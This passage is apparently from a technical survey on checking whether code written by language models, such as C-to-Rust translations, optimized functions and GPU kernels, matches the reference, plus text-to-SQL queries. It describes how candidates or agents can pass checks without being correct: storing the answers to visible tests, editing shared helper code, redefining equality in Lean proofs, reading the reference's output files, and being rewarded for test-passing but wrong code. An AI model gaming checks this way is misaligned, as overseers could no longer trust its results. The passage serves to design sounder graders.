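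Finally, the grader groups the failures by cause. Hassnain defines a *defect* as one faulty mechanism in the Rust source, however many inputs trigger it. The translation of libcsv, for example, failed 12 of 360 test cases, but it had only one defect, because all 12 failures came from the confusion over empty fields described earlier. A different set of test files would have changed the number of failures but not the number of defects.

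### What N matching inputs show

The earlier formula from Ravuri and Amarasinghe, (1 − δ)^m, gives the chance that m random tests all miss a difference. Setting it to 5% and solving for δ, the share of inputs on which the programs differ, gives roughly

δ ≈ 3/m

So after 1,000 matching inputs, the grader can be fairly confident that the programs differ on less than 0.3% of inputs like those tested. Runtime Verification reports that, after it fixed one mismatch, its fuzzer found no difference in 54,019 runs. If those runs were independent, the programs would be unlikely to differ on more than about one input in 18,000. But fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones, so the formula gives only a rough estimate here.

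The share δ is also relative to the inputs the generator produces. Syzygy's generator never made an empty file, so the fault on empty files had a δ of zero, and more runs would not have found it. Inputs from an attacker, or from a user with unusual data, do not follow the generator's distribution.

Code coverage helps find code that the test inputs missed. Runtime Verification's runs took 93% of the possible jumps between blocks of code, and anyone can inspect the other 7%. But executing a line does not show that it is correct. The VERT case below includes a wrong function that gives the right answers for 0 and 1, even though those inputs execute every line.

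### The re-test of eleven translators

Hassnain looked for every C-to-Rust translator that uses a language model, was public by the end of October 2026, and reports a success rate from an automatic check. There were 34. In 25 of them, the model revises its Rust after seeing how it behaves on test inputs, and only six of the 25 report results on inputs that this repair loop never used. Only one of the 34, Heimdall, tested its check by giving it translations known to be wrong.

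Eleven of the systems had releases that included both the original C and their own Rust in a form Hassnain could run. Seven appear earlier in this account, and the other four are SACTOR, RustMap, His2Trans and PtrTrans. Hassnain ran the released Rust against the C and looked up what each system's own check had recorded.

A re-test can miss faults too, so Hassnain used *mutation testing* to measure how well it catches them. The scripts took Rust code that agreed with the C, planted one small bug at a time, such as a swapped operator or an off-by-one constant, and reran the tests. The last column shows how many of these bugs the tests caught.

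| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's check | Planted bugs the re-test caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% in integer functions, 60% in the rest |
| Fluorine | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | No figure |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
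| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | No record | No figure |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No record | No figure |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No record | 91% |

Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code follows a bug fix or a recorded output instead of the C code. The last one involves right-shifting a negative number.

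The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. For three others, it ran such an input but compared only part of the result. Checks that compared full outputs on such inputs generally caught the defect. Fluorine's fuzzer rejected all six of its defective files, and ACTOR's recorded inputs expose defects only in translations that ACTOR had rejected.

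VERT and ACTOR account for 74 of the 86 wrongly accepted translations, so the total depends heavily on two systems. More than half of ACTOR's have only the number-reading differences described earlier, which some owners would not mind. Several of the systems used models that are now old, so the table is weak evidence of how well current models translate. It is better evidence about the checks, which do not improve just because a system uses a newer model.

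The study is a preprint by a single author. A language-model assistant grouped the failures into defects, classified them, and decided which to exclude, and the author relabeled only 12 cases by hand. Any mistakes by the assistant are more likely to affect whether a defect is classed as an outright error or an extreme-input case than whether it exists, because every counted defect has an input that exposes it and a cause confirmed in the source code.

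The planted-bug results suggest that 160 is an undercount. In the re-test of C2SaferRust, the tests caught only 20% of 1,892 planted bugs, and 619 of the bugs they missed were in code that no test input had executed. Where the re-test caught few planted bugs, a translation without a reported defect may still be wrong.

### A comparison that never ran

VERT's records list this pair, slightly shortened here, as having passed both its fuzzer and its bounded check with Kani:

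```c
int f_gold(int n) { return n * (2 * n - 1); }
```

```rust
fn f_gold(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n { result += i * 2 - 1; }
    result
}
```

The C function returns the n-th hexagonal number. The Rust function adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n².

| n | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 12 | 276 | 144 |

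Almost any test would have caught this. Hassnain found that the released fuzzing command only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with any. For the other 504, the fuzzer has nothing to run, so it reports no failures.

In the design Yang and colleagues describe, the model checker gives both functions the same symbolic input and asserts that their outputs match. The released code instead calls the candidate with the fixed value 12 and lets n be 0 or 1 in VERT's machine-made copy of the C code. Comparing results for different inputs should make almost every translation fail, including correct ones. None failed, because the check never reached the assertion. Hassnain found that the assertion was also never reached in any of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's records, 21 of which belong to defective translations.

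A pass like this is a *vacuous pass*. A loop bound can cause one, as in this sketch:

```rust
let r = candidate(12);          // the loop needs 12 passes
assert!(r == reference(n));
```

VERT's bounded check ignores runs that exceed the loop bound. With a bound of 10, it ignores the only run of `candidate(12)`, leaving no run that could violate the assertion.

VERT's records do not show which settings produced its passes, so the passes may have come from a different setup than the released one. Still, the pass counts from VERT's own experiment, given in the previous section, warrant some caution.

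Running the fuzzer properly would not have been enough to fix the check. When Hassnain let it generate inputs for 30 seconds per function, it reported failures in 24 of the 36 defective integer functions, but only six of those failures were real differences on inputs where the C code has no undefined behavior.

### Auditing the check

You can test for a vacuous pass by replacing the assertion with one that always fails and rerunning the check. If the check still passes, it never reached the assertion. For a fuzzer or a test suite, it is enough to count the comparisons and treat zero as a failure. Either test would have caught the problem in VERT.

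A reachable assertion can still miss bugs, so the grader should also plant bugs in a candidate that the check has already accepted and see whether the check now rejects it. The bugs it misses can show where the check is weak. Some are in code that no input executes, and some are in code whose effects the check does not compare. Others don't change the program's behavior, such as replacing `i < n` with `i != n` in a loop that counts up from 0 when n is not negative. A person has to remove these before the share of bugs caught is a useful measure of the check.

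Ye and colleagues planted bugs in the original programs to compare two sets of tests. Of 36 bugs, the tests their agents wrote caught 28, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 17. On a larger set of 190, the agents' tests caught 53%. During porting, each bug the tests missed became a target for new tests. Without that feedback, the finished ports' pass rate on the hidden tests was about ten percentage points lower.

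Planted bugs can also reveal a kind of fault that the method cannot detect. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that translates eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and compares each translation with the original by symbolic execution. Many of these programs keep counters that several processors update at once. An *atomic* addition reads, adds and writes in one step that no other processor can interrupt. If a translation uses an ordinary addition instead, two processors can read the same old value, and one update is lost. Symbolic execution follows one run at a time, so it cannot distinguish the two versions. Heimdall therefore counts the atomic instructions in both compiled programs and rejects a translation that has fewer than the original. Its developers call this a coarse heuristic, since equal counts do not show that the atomic instructions are in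 the right places.

Some inputs must stay hidden from whatever produces the candidate. A repair loop sends each failing input back to the model, so the final candidate is almost guaranteed to pass those inputs. Ye and colleagues' port of the archiver 7-Zip to Lean passed 541 of the 579 tests generated during the work (93%), but only 554 of the 883 hidden tests (63%). They attribute the gap to behavior that the generated tests had not yet covered, and their list of such behavior still had 938 entries when the budget ran out. They ran the hidden tests only once, because a developer who keeps adjusting the system to improve its hidden score gradually fits it to those tests.

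The comparison has to cover the whole output. The three partial comparisons in the re-test show how a sensible-looking shortcut lets a fault through:

- One of SACTOR's translated programs, a poker calculator, contains a stub that returns true for every card. The project's test prints the failure but exits with code 0, and SACTOR reads only the exit code.
- RustMap's version of the compressor bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, so the ordinary bzip2 program refuses to decompress it. The check first ran a recovery tool, which skipped the damage.
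- C2SaferRust's `head` drops the last part of its output when it reads from a pipe. The acceptance test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a device that rejects everything written to it, so the test sees only the error message and the exit status.

Developers should also release exactly the code that passed. One of Fluorine's functions packs four bytes into a 32-bit number. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992, while the released Rust adds the bytes and returns 337. Fluorine's fuzzer had rejected this version, which was the first attempt, but the release contains it in place of the accepted one. The same happened to 20 of the 286 files, six of which are defective. Developers could prevent this by recording a hash of each file when the check accepts it and comparing the hashes before release.

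### Separating the candidate from the reference

An audit can still fail, even without any intent to cheat, if the candidate has access to the reference or the grader's files. Suppose both programs sort a file and write the result to `out.txt`. If the reference runs first in the same directory, a candidate that does nothing passes because the correct file is already there. Each run therefore needs a fresh directory, and the candidate should not have access to the reference program or the stored answers. In translation, the grader should also search the candidate's code for calls to the original, but in optimization a guarded call to the original is legitimate.

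The candidate's author must not be able to change the reference either. An agent working in a shared codebase could edit a helper function that both versions call, and the two would still agree, but on new behavior. Ye and colleagues avoid this by moving only the agent's new definitions and proofs into a fresh copy of the repository, where every existing definition must stay byte-for-byte identical to the original.

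Proofs add more ways to change what is being checked. Ye and colleagues allow only three standard axioms, and their checker looks for others in every auxiliary definition as well as the final proof. They also reject new definitions that would change what "equal" means for the types involved. Lean lets a programmer attach separate compiled code to a definition, so a theorem could be about one function while the computer runs another. Their checker forbids this and also rejects proof steps that rely on running compiled code, because the kernel does not check those steps.

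When a solver or model checker accepts an incorrect program, the cause is usually a precondition that excludes too many inputs. The grader should therefore write the preconditions and the test harness, and the candidate's author should submit only the code and, if the task requires one, its proof.

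## Grading optimized and refactored code

When someone optimizes a program, the original code defines what the new code must compute, and graders measure the speedup by timing the code on a chosen set of inputs, the *workload*. Ye and colleagues point out that speedup has no upper limit like a 100% pass rate, so a benchmark that measures it stays useful as agents improve.

Whether the agent can safely see the workload depends on how correctness is checked. If the check is a set of tests, an agent that sees the inputs can store their answers and return wrong results for everything else. If the agent has to prove f = f′, stored answers can at most speed up the computation on those inputs, because the candidate must still be right on all the others. A developer can then safely tell the agent what a typical input looks like.

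### Accepting faster code on tests

Most systems that optimize code with language models still rely on tests. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko et al., 2026) describes ACCLAIM, a system in which one model decides when to call the ordinary compiler and when to have another model rewrite the C, LLVM IR or assembly. A separate model writes tests, and a candidate counts as correct if it passes them all. On a standard set of C programs, the optimized code ran 1.25 times as fast on average as the output of Clang's `-O3`. The paper cites error rates of 10% to 90% for code that language models optimize, so the tests have many errors to catch.

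Their opening example counts the 1 bits in all the integers from 1 to k. The original loops over the integers and then over the bits of each. The model's version counts how many of the integers have a 1 in each bit position. For k = 5, three integers have the lowest bit set (1, 3 and 5), two have the next (2 and 3) and two have the third (4 and 5), for a total of 7.

Rewrites like this are awkward to test because the original code is slowest on the inputs that matter most. At k = 100 million it takes billions of steps, so a test suite will mostly use small k. Optimized code also tends to have more special cases. A loop that handles eight elements at a time needs separate code for the leftovers, and tests on arrays of 8, 16 and 64 elements never run that code.

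Test results can also serve as a training reward. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model that rewrites assembly code with a 96.0% test pass rate and an average speedup of 1.47 times over GCC's `-O3`. Some of the passing programs may be wrong on untested inputs, and the training would have rewarded those too.

### The audit of GPU kernels

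A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and machine-learning software spends most of its time in a few dozen kinds, such as matrix multiplication. Developers keep rewriting kernels for speed, and benchmarks now ask language models to do it. The usual check runs the candidate and a trusted version on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts the candidate if every output satisfies

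|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |f(x)|

This check can accept a kernel that computes nothing and returns all zeros. For example, softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, every probability is below 0.003, so zeros are close enough to pass.

The 39.5% figure that Ye and colleagues cite comes from *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026). Shah and Shrestha took a public collection of kernels that a language-model system had written to replace modules of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They kept the kinds of operation they wanted to study and dropped kernels that failed because of the researchers' own setup, which left 2,638. They ran each kernel through ten checks, using the original PyTorch module as the reference.

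| What the kernel does wrong | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns an ordinary number where the reference returns infinity or NaN ("not a number") | 868 |
| Gives wrong values on more varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 608 |
| Fails on inputs of a different size | 420 |
| Keeps a running total in lower precision than the reference | 352 |
| Gives different results when run again on the same input | 126 |

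Checks failed on 62.1% of the kernels. Some of these failures depend on how much error a grader tolerates, so Shah and Shrestha also counted the kernels with faults that are failures at any tolerance, such as a missing NaN, a changing answer or a crash. They found 1,043 such kernels, or 39.5%.

The 39.5% depends heavily on whether the input domain includes infinities and NaN. Without the check for them, inexcusable faults fall from 1,043 to 229, which is 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha include these inputs because each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for a module that passes NaN through. Their argument is strong for kernels used in training, where a NaN is often the first sign of a problem and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides that problem. For a caller that never passes infinities or NaN, 8.7% is closer to the relevant figure, although it still leaves out most of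 the wrong values on varied inputs.

The collection does not record whether each kernel passed a correctness check, so Shah and Shrestha assumed the system had accepted any kernel with a recorded speedup. To check that their own tests were not too strict, they ran KernelBench's standard check, which has a 0.01 tolerance, on the same kernels. It accepted 1,487 kernels that their tests had rejected and rejected only 14 that their tests had accepted. They also traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under a tight enough tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the audit.

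One kernel multiplies matrices 4.04 times as fast as the original, partly because it returns the same block of memory on every call instead of a new one. This reuse also causes a bug, because a second call overwrites the first result even if the caller still needs it. A test that compares each result immediately after the call doesn't detect the bug.

The fault rate varies with the source of the kernels. In a second collection, of 213 kernels written by another system, Shah and Shrestha found faults in 20.2%, excluding differences in precision. Most of the faulty kernels failed on new input sizes, and only one gave wrong values. The rate is lower still in production libraries. *Racer* (2026) compared kernels with references by symbolic execution and found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 libraries. Some of those kernels read uninitialized memory, which often happens to contain zeros during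 testing.

Other faults need checks beyond comparing results. *SentryWard* (2026) examined 189 kernel configurations and verified 105. Only two computed something different from their references. The tool flagged 64 others, mostly for possible data races or because the program might release memory that a kernel was still using.

A harness can also reject good kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. One was an unfixed random seed, which gave the candidate different starting weights from the reference, so it could not match. Running a known-correct kernel through the whole process caught four of the ten.

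### Refactorings that changed behavior

Refactoring has the same constraint as optimization but usually no clock. The changes look safer, since the aim is only to tidy the code. Suppose a function removes duplicates from a list:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out: out.append(x)
    return out
```

A model might simplify the body to `return list(set(xs))`. Both versions turn `[1, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2]`, but only the original keeps the order of first appearance. Given `[3, 1, 2]`, the simplified version returns `[1, 2, 3]`. `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` keeps the order but raises an error if the elements are lists, which the original handles.

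Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often LLMs change a program's behavior when they refactor it. They took 364 Python solutions from three coding benchmarks and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, to simplify it. The prompt told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. A fuzzer ran the old and new versions on 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, and the study counted any difference in output as a change in behavior.

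Of the 4,368 refactorings, Dristi and Dwyer dropped those that timed out or did not compile, which left 3,538. The share that changed behavior ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was about 26% for both simplifications and optimizations, and higher for whole programs than for single functions.

The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 changed programs, or about 21.7%. If every unchanged program also passes its tests, a team relying on those tests would accept 2,807 programs, and 202 of them (about 7%) would be wrong. The true share may be higher, because the fuzzer can miss differences too.

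More tests did not help much. The benchmark with the most tests per problem, 21 on average, missed 22.4% of the wrong programs, while the one with three missed 21.7%. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. The models in the study are old, and current ones probably break less code, but the tests have not improved.

### Training on Alive2's verdicts

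Code that stays in LLVM IR can go to Alive2 instead of to tests. *LLM-VeriOpt* describes a model with only 3 billion parameters that learns to imitate one of LLVM's optimizations, `instcombine`, which replaces short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones. In the main training stage, each attempt earns the reward

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to LLVM's own result. The last term, b, measures how similar the text is to LLVM's result, from 0 to 1.

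| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b |
| Alive2 refutes it or cannot decide | 1 + b |
| Alive2 proves it, but it differs from LLVM's result | 2 + b |
| Alive2 proves it, and it is identical to LLVM's result | 4 |

An undecided verdict earns no more reward than a refutation, so the model gains nothing by writing code that stalls Alive2. The similarity term gives partial credit and reduces the incentive to return the input unchanged. A later stage drops the comparison with LLVM and rewards speed, but only if Alive2 proves the code correct and the code is faster than the input. Any other output, including an unchanged copy, gets zero reward.

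The team tested the model on 4,386 functions:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct, and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved correct, but only a copy | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Proved wrong | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Before training, the model passed on 73.2% of the functions, mostly by copying the original code. The trained model gets slightly more functions wrong because it changes nearly all of them, but those errors never reach a user, since the system keeps the original code whenever Alive2 does not prove the new version equivalent. The trained model's code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. It was faster than `instcombine`'s code on 20.1% of the functions and slower on 22.6%. These speeds are estimates made by adding up LLVM's cost for each instruction,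 not timings.

The low share of undecided verdicts comes partly from how the team chose the functions. They kept only short functions for which Alive2 had already proved LLVM's own optimization correct, which excluded any that timed out. On SQLite, Alive2 left about four fifths of the changes undecided. A system that keeps the original code when Alive2 can't decide would leave most code like SQLite's unchanged.

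Other systems run into the same limit. The optimizer in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) returns failed attempts to the model for another try, but it did not outperform an existing optimizer with hand-written rules, and the checking pushed the model toward conservative edits. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that symbolic checks cover too little of what language models write, and adds runtime checks. For instance, if a rewritten loop is correct only when two arrays do not overlap, the program can compare their addresses first and run the original loop if they overlap.

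*T-LLM Compiler*, by Fazel, Gamage and colleagues (2026), describes the system mentioned earlier that fills the gap with a model as judge. Its false-acceptance rate, which usually means the share of wrong candidates that a check accepts, is 33.8%. Suppose 264 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, the rate that Dristi and Dwyer found. The check would accept about 89 wrong candidates and at most 736 correct ones, so at least about 11% of the accepted code would be wrong. Tests would have let fewer wrong candidates through in the refactoring study, although the programs differ too much for a fair comparison.

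Using a better model as the judge would not remove the difficulty. Shah and Shrestha point out that a judge's error rate depends on both the model and the kind of code, so someone has to measure it again for each use. A wrong judgment also comes with no counterexample or proof that anyone could check.

### Faster functions with proofs

Ye and colleagues require a proof for every rewrite. They gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the 189 reference functions from the benchmark Verina, one at a time, each with a theorem to prove stating that the new function equals the old. Lean had to accept the proof, and the agents never saw the inputs used for timing. The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 functions, 21 of them on a second attempt at the 54 functions where the first had failed.

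Most gains were small. The median speedup was 1.117 times, counting a function with no improvement as 1, and only 38 of the 189 functions ran more than twice as fast. The median gain is about the size of the timing noise between identical programs described in the first section, so it would mean little without the repeated runs.

The large gains came from new algorithms. One reference finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the most elements one can pick, in order, so that each is larger than the last. For `[3, 1, 2, 4]` the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 4. In Python, the reference is roughly:

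```python
def lis(nums, prev=None):
    if not nums: return 0
    x, rest = nums[0], nums[1:]
    skip = lis(rest, prev)
    if prev is None or prev < x:
        return max(1 + lis(rest, x), skip)
    return skip
```

At each element it tries both taking and skipping it, and `prev` is the last element taken. An increasing list of 20 numbers has about a million combinations of choices. The agent's version works from the end of the list and stores, for each element, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there:

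```python
def query(table, prev):
    return max((n for v, n in table if prev is None or prev < v), default=0)

def build(nums):
    if not nums: return []
    x, table = nums[0], build(nums[1:])
    return [(x, 1 + query(table, x))] + table

def lis_fast(nums): return query(build(nums), None)
```

For `[3, 1, 2, 4]` the table is `[(3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1)]`, and its largest length is 3. A list of 20 numbers now takes 210 table lookups. On the timing inputs, the new version was about 4,468 times as fast as the old one.

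The theorem says that `lis_fast(nums)` equals `lis(nums)`. A direct induction on the list gets stuck, because the reference calls itself with `prev` set to `x`, while the theorem only covers calls where `prev` is `None`. The agent therefore proved a stronger lemma: for every list `nums` and every value of `prev`,

query(build(nums), prev) = lis(nums, prev)

For an empty list both sides are 0. Otherwise the list is x followed by `rest`, and the induction hypothesis is the lemma for `rest` with any value of `prev`. If T is `build(rest)`, the new table is T with the entry (x, 1 + query(T, x)) in front.

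If `prev` is `None` or less than x, the query includes the new entry, and the left side is the larger of 1 + query(T, x) and query(T, prev). By the assumption, these equal 1 + lis(rest, x) and lis(rest, prev), which are the reference's two choices. If `prev` is at least x, the query ignores the new entry and the reference must skip x, so both sides equal lis(rest, prev). The proof applies the assumption to both x and `prev`, so the lemma has to cover every value of `prev`. Setting `prev` to `None` then gives the theorem.

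A failed proof does not show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is unfinished. Sometimes the agent chooses a rewrite that is easy to prove equivalent to the reference. For example, one reference builds a sequence by appending to a list, which is slow in Lean. The agent kept every step but changed the list to an array. The proof only had to relate each array to the list it represents, and the function ran about 125 times as fast.

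### Proved rewrites in whole applications

Few real applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a tool that uses agents to port C, C++, Go and Rust programs to Lean. Three agents port each program in different ways. One ports everything at once, one works through groups of related behavior such as a subcommand or an output format, and one keeps a list of every group and its status. Other agents write tests, and an ordinary program picks the port that best matches the original. Repair agents then fix that port, and a fix stays only if it makes a failing test pass without breaking a passing one.

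Across 40 programs, the ports passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals pass, against 68.17% for a single agent. Much of the gain came from having several ports to choose from, since using the single best of the three approaches for all programs gave 72.96%.

The agents then optimized 17 of the ports and produced 92 proved rewrites, with a median speedup of 1.402 times. One port removed duplicates from a list by filtering the whole result before adding each item. The agent replaced this with a single backward pass and a set of titles already seen. A similar change broke the order in the `dedupe` example, but here the proof shows that the new code keeps the last entry for each title, as the old code did.

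The speedups were smaller once the functions were back in their applications. Ye and colleagues timed 51 scenarios, three per application. Of these, 47 ran faster, and the average speedup over all 51 was 1.12 times. Rewriting part of a program speeds up only that part. The average speedup for a single function was 1.864 times, so if the rewritten part takes 23% of the running time and speeds up by that much, the whole program takes 0.77 + 0.23/1.864 ≈ 0.89 of its old time, a speedup of about 1.12. The agents left out functions that do input or output, so reading and writing files took as long as before.

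The optimized Lean ports are still much slower than the original programs. Optimization raised the ports' speed from about 0.13 to about 0.15 times that of the originals, and the optimized version was faster than the original in only 3 of the 51 scenarios.

The proofs also start from the port, and only tests link the port to the C or Go original, so any fault in the port carries over to the optimized version. For Rust, Ye and colleagues suggest a shorter route using Aeneas, an existing tool that translates part of the language into Lean functions. An agent could optimize the Rust code itself, translate both versions and prove the translations equal. The Rust program would keep its speed, and the reader would have to trust Aeneas instead of a set of tests.

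## Grading database queries written from questions

In *text-to-SQL*, a model takes a question in English and answers it by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks compare the model's query with the *gold query*, a reference solution that a person has written for the question.

The model receives the question and the database's *schema*, a description of its tables and columns. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, has 1,534 public development questions about 11 databases on subjects such as schools, hospital patients and motor racing.

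### Execution accuracy

Most benchmarks run the gold query and the candidate on one stored database and accept the candidate if the results match. A model's *execution accuracy* is the share of questions on which they match. Each query takes a whole database D as input, so the benchmark checks f(D) = f′(D) for a single D, while equivalence requires it for every database with that schema.

One BIRD question is about districts where the average income is above $8,000 but no more than $9,000. In simplified form, the two queries filter the income column like this:

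```sql
WHERE income BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000        -- gold
WHERE income > 8000 AND income <= 9000    -- candidate
```

The two queries differ on a district with an income of exactly 8,000, because `BETWEEN` includes both ends. Incomes in the test database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so the results match and the candidate passes. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpotIt+* that the gold query is the wrong one. If the annotator had written the right condition and the model had written `BETWEEN`, the model's mistake would also have passed.

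Such coincidences are common when the test data is small or sparse. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a candidate query that omits a condition on salary but passes because every relevant employee in the test data meets that condition. If the correct result is an empty table, any wrong query that returns no rows also passes.

Execution accuracy can also reject a good answer. For "List the names of all the people", one query may return first and last names in two columns and another may combine them into one. Either would satisfy most users, but the rows don't match.

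### Comparing rows as sets, bags or lists

Two results can contain the same rows in a different order or a different number of times. Suppose a table holds three orders from March, placed by Ana, Ben and Ana. These queries list the customers:

```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders;                      -- Ana, Ben, Ana
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders;             -- Ana, Ben
SELECT customer FROM orders ORDER BY customer;    -- Ana, Ana, Ben
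```

A grader can compare results in three ways:

| Comparison | What must match | Plain query and `DISTINCT` | Plain query and `ORDER BY` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Which rows appear | Same | Same |
| Bag | Which rows appear, and how often | Different | Same |
| List | Rows, repeats and order | Different | Different |

BIRD compares query results as sets, so it ignores repeated rows. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, object that this treats a query with `DISTINCT` and one without it as equally good answers to every question. Ignoring repeats is reasonable for a list of customers, but if someone is adding up a list of payments, dropping a repeated amount gives the wrong total.

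Row order should count only when the question requires a particular order. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, compare row order only if at least one query contains `ORDER BY`, since a database may return unsorted rows in any order.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Instead of relying on one stored database, a grader can search for a database on which the two queries differ. VeriEQL, a bounded checker for SQL, does this with an SMT solver. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, built a grader for text-to-SQL on top of it. Their simplest example compares these queries on a table R:

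```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Suppose R has one row, and let x stand for its `id`. For each query, the checker creates a possible result row and a flag for whether that row is deleted. The formula for the query with `id > 1` requires the result row to exist and hold x if x > 1, and to be marked as deleted if x ≤ 1. The formula for the other query is the same with 2 in place of 1. The checker then adds the condition that the results differ and passes both formulas and this condition to the solver.

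| x | Result of `id > 1` | Result of `id > 2` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No rows | No rows |
| 2 | One row, 2 | No rows |
| 3 or more | One row, x | One row, x |

The only solution is x = 2, so a table whose only row is 2 is the counterexample. For larger tables, when the results are compared as sets, they match if every undeleted row of each result equals some undeleted row of the other.

SpotIt limits the number of rows in each table, starting at one and going up to five, so the first counterexample it finds is as small as possible and easy to read. In the team's experiment, raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, and going past three added few. But some mistakes only show up with more than five rows. If a question is about customers with at least five orders and the candidate query has `COUNT(*) > 5` instead of `>= 5`, a table of five orders shows the error.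 If the question is about at least six orders and the candidate has `> 6`, exposing the error takes six rows, so SpotIt would accept the query. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a system without this limit, which proves in Lean that two queries return equal results on every database with the schema.

Klopfenstein and colleagues also had to extend VeriEQL to cover strings and dates, which are common in BIRD. VeriEQL stored a date as one integer, which is enough to order dates but not to extract the year. SpotIt uses three integers for year, month and day, with constraints that rule out impossible dates, including 29 February outside leap years. It also models operations such as extracting a substring or matching a prefix, and SQL's automatic type conversions. These additions raised the share of query pairs that the checker could encode from 84–87% to 94–97%, depending on the text-to-SQL method.

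Before reporting a counterexample, SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real database system and discards it if the results agree. The results differed for between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples.

### Ten methods, graded again

The team obtained the answers of ten text-to-SQL methods to 1,533 BIRD questions and ran SpotIt on every answer that had passed the benchmark's own test. These are the six methods that had scored highest:

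| Method | Execution accuracy | Accuracy with SpotIt | Drop in points | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% | 58.80% | 12.5 | 1 → 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 59.84% | 10.7 | 2 → 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 55.87% | 13.5 | 3 → 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 59.45% | 9.8 | 4 → 2 |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.17% | 58.54% | 10.6 | 5 → 4 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 56.58% | 11.1 | 6 → 5 |

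The other four methods kept places seven to ten. The paper's introduction gives the drop in accuracy as 11.3% to 14.2%, but its results work out to 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The drop grows to 10.2 to 14.3 points when the team also tries each counterexample on the other methods' answers. If SpotIt can't encode a pair of queries or runs out of time, the candidate still counts as correct, so the share of answers that match the gold query may be even lower.

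Some of these differences could never affect a user, because the solver can invent absurd data. For the question about incomes, SpotIt's counterexample included a district named "2147483648". Tremante and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the benchmark's databases, such as the range of a number or the allowed values of a category, and restricted the solver to data that fit them. In their experiment, the drop was 8.7 to 12.5 points without these constraints and 6.1 to 8.8 points with them.

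The constraints are preconditions, and they can be too narrow. Restricting incomes to the range in the test database, 8,110 to 12,541, would exclude 8,000 and hide the difference. The team had a language model drop or widen constraints that seemed to hold only by chance in the data, and it kept 1,916 of 6,264. With the remaining constraints, the solver found the difference at 8,000 again, this time in a district that belonged to the Prague region but was still named "2147483648".

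### Two disagreements

A counterexample shows that two queries differ, but someone still has to decide which one answers the question. Klopfenstein and colleagues work through two cases from BIRD's medical database.

In one, the question is about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, recorded in the column `rnp`. The values `-` and `+-` both count as normal. The two conditions are:

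```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'              -- gold
WHERE NOT rnp IN ('-', '+-')          -- candidate
```

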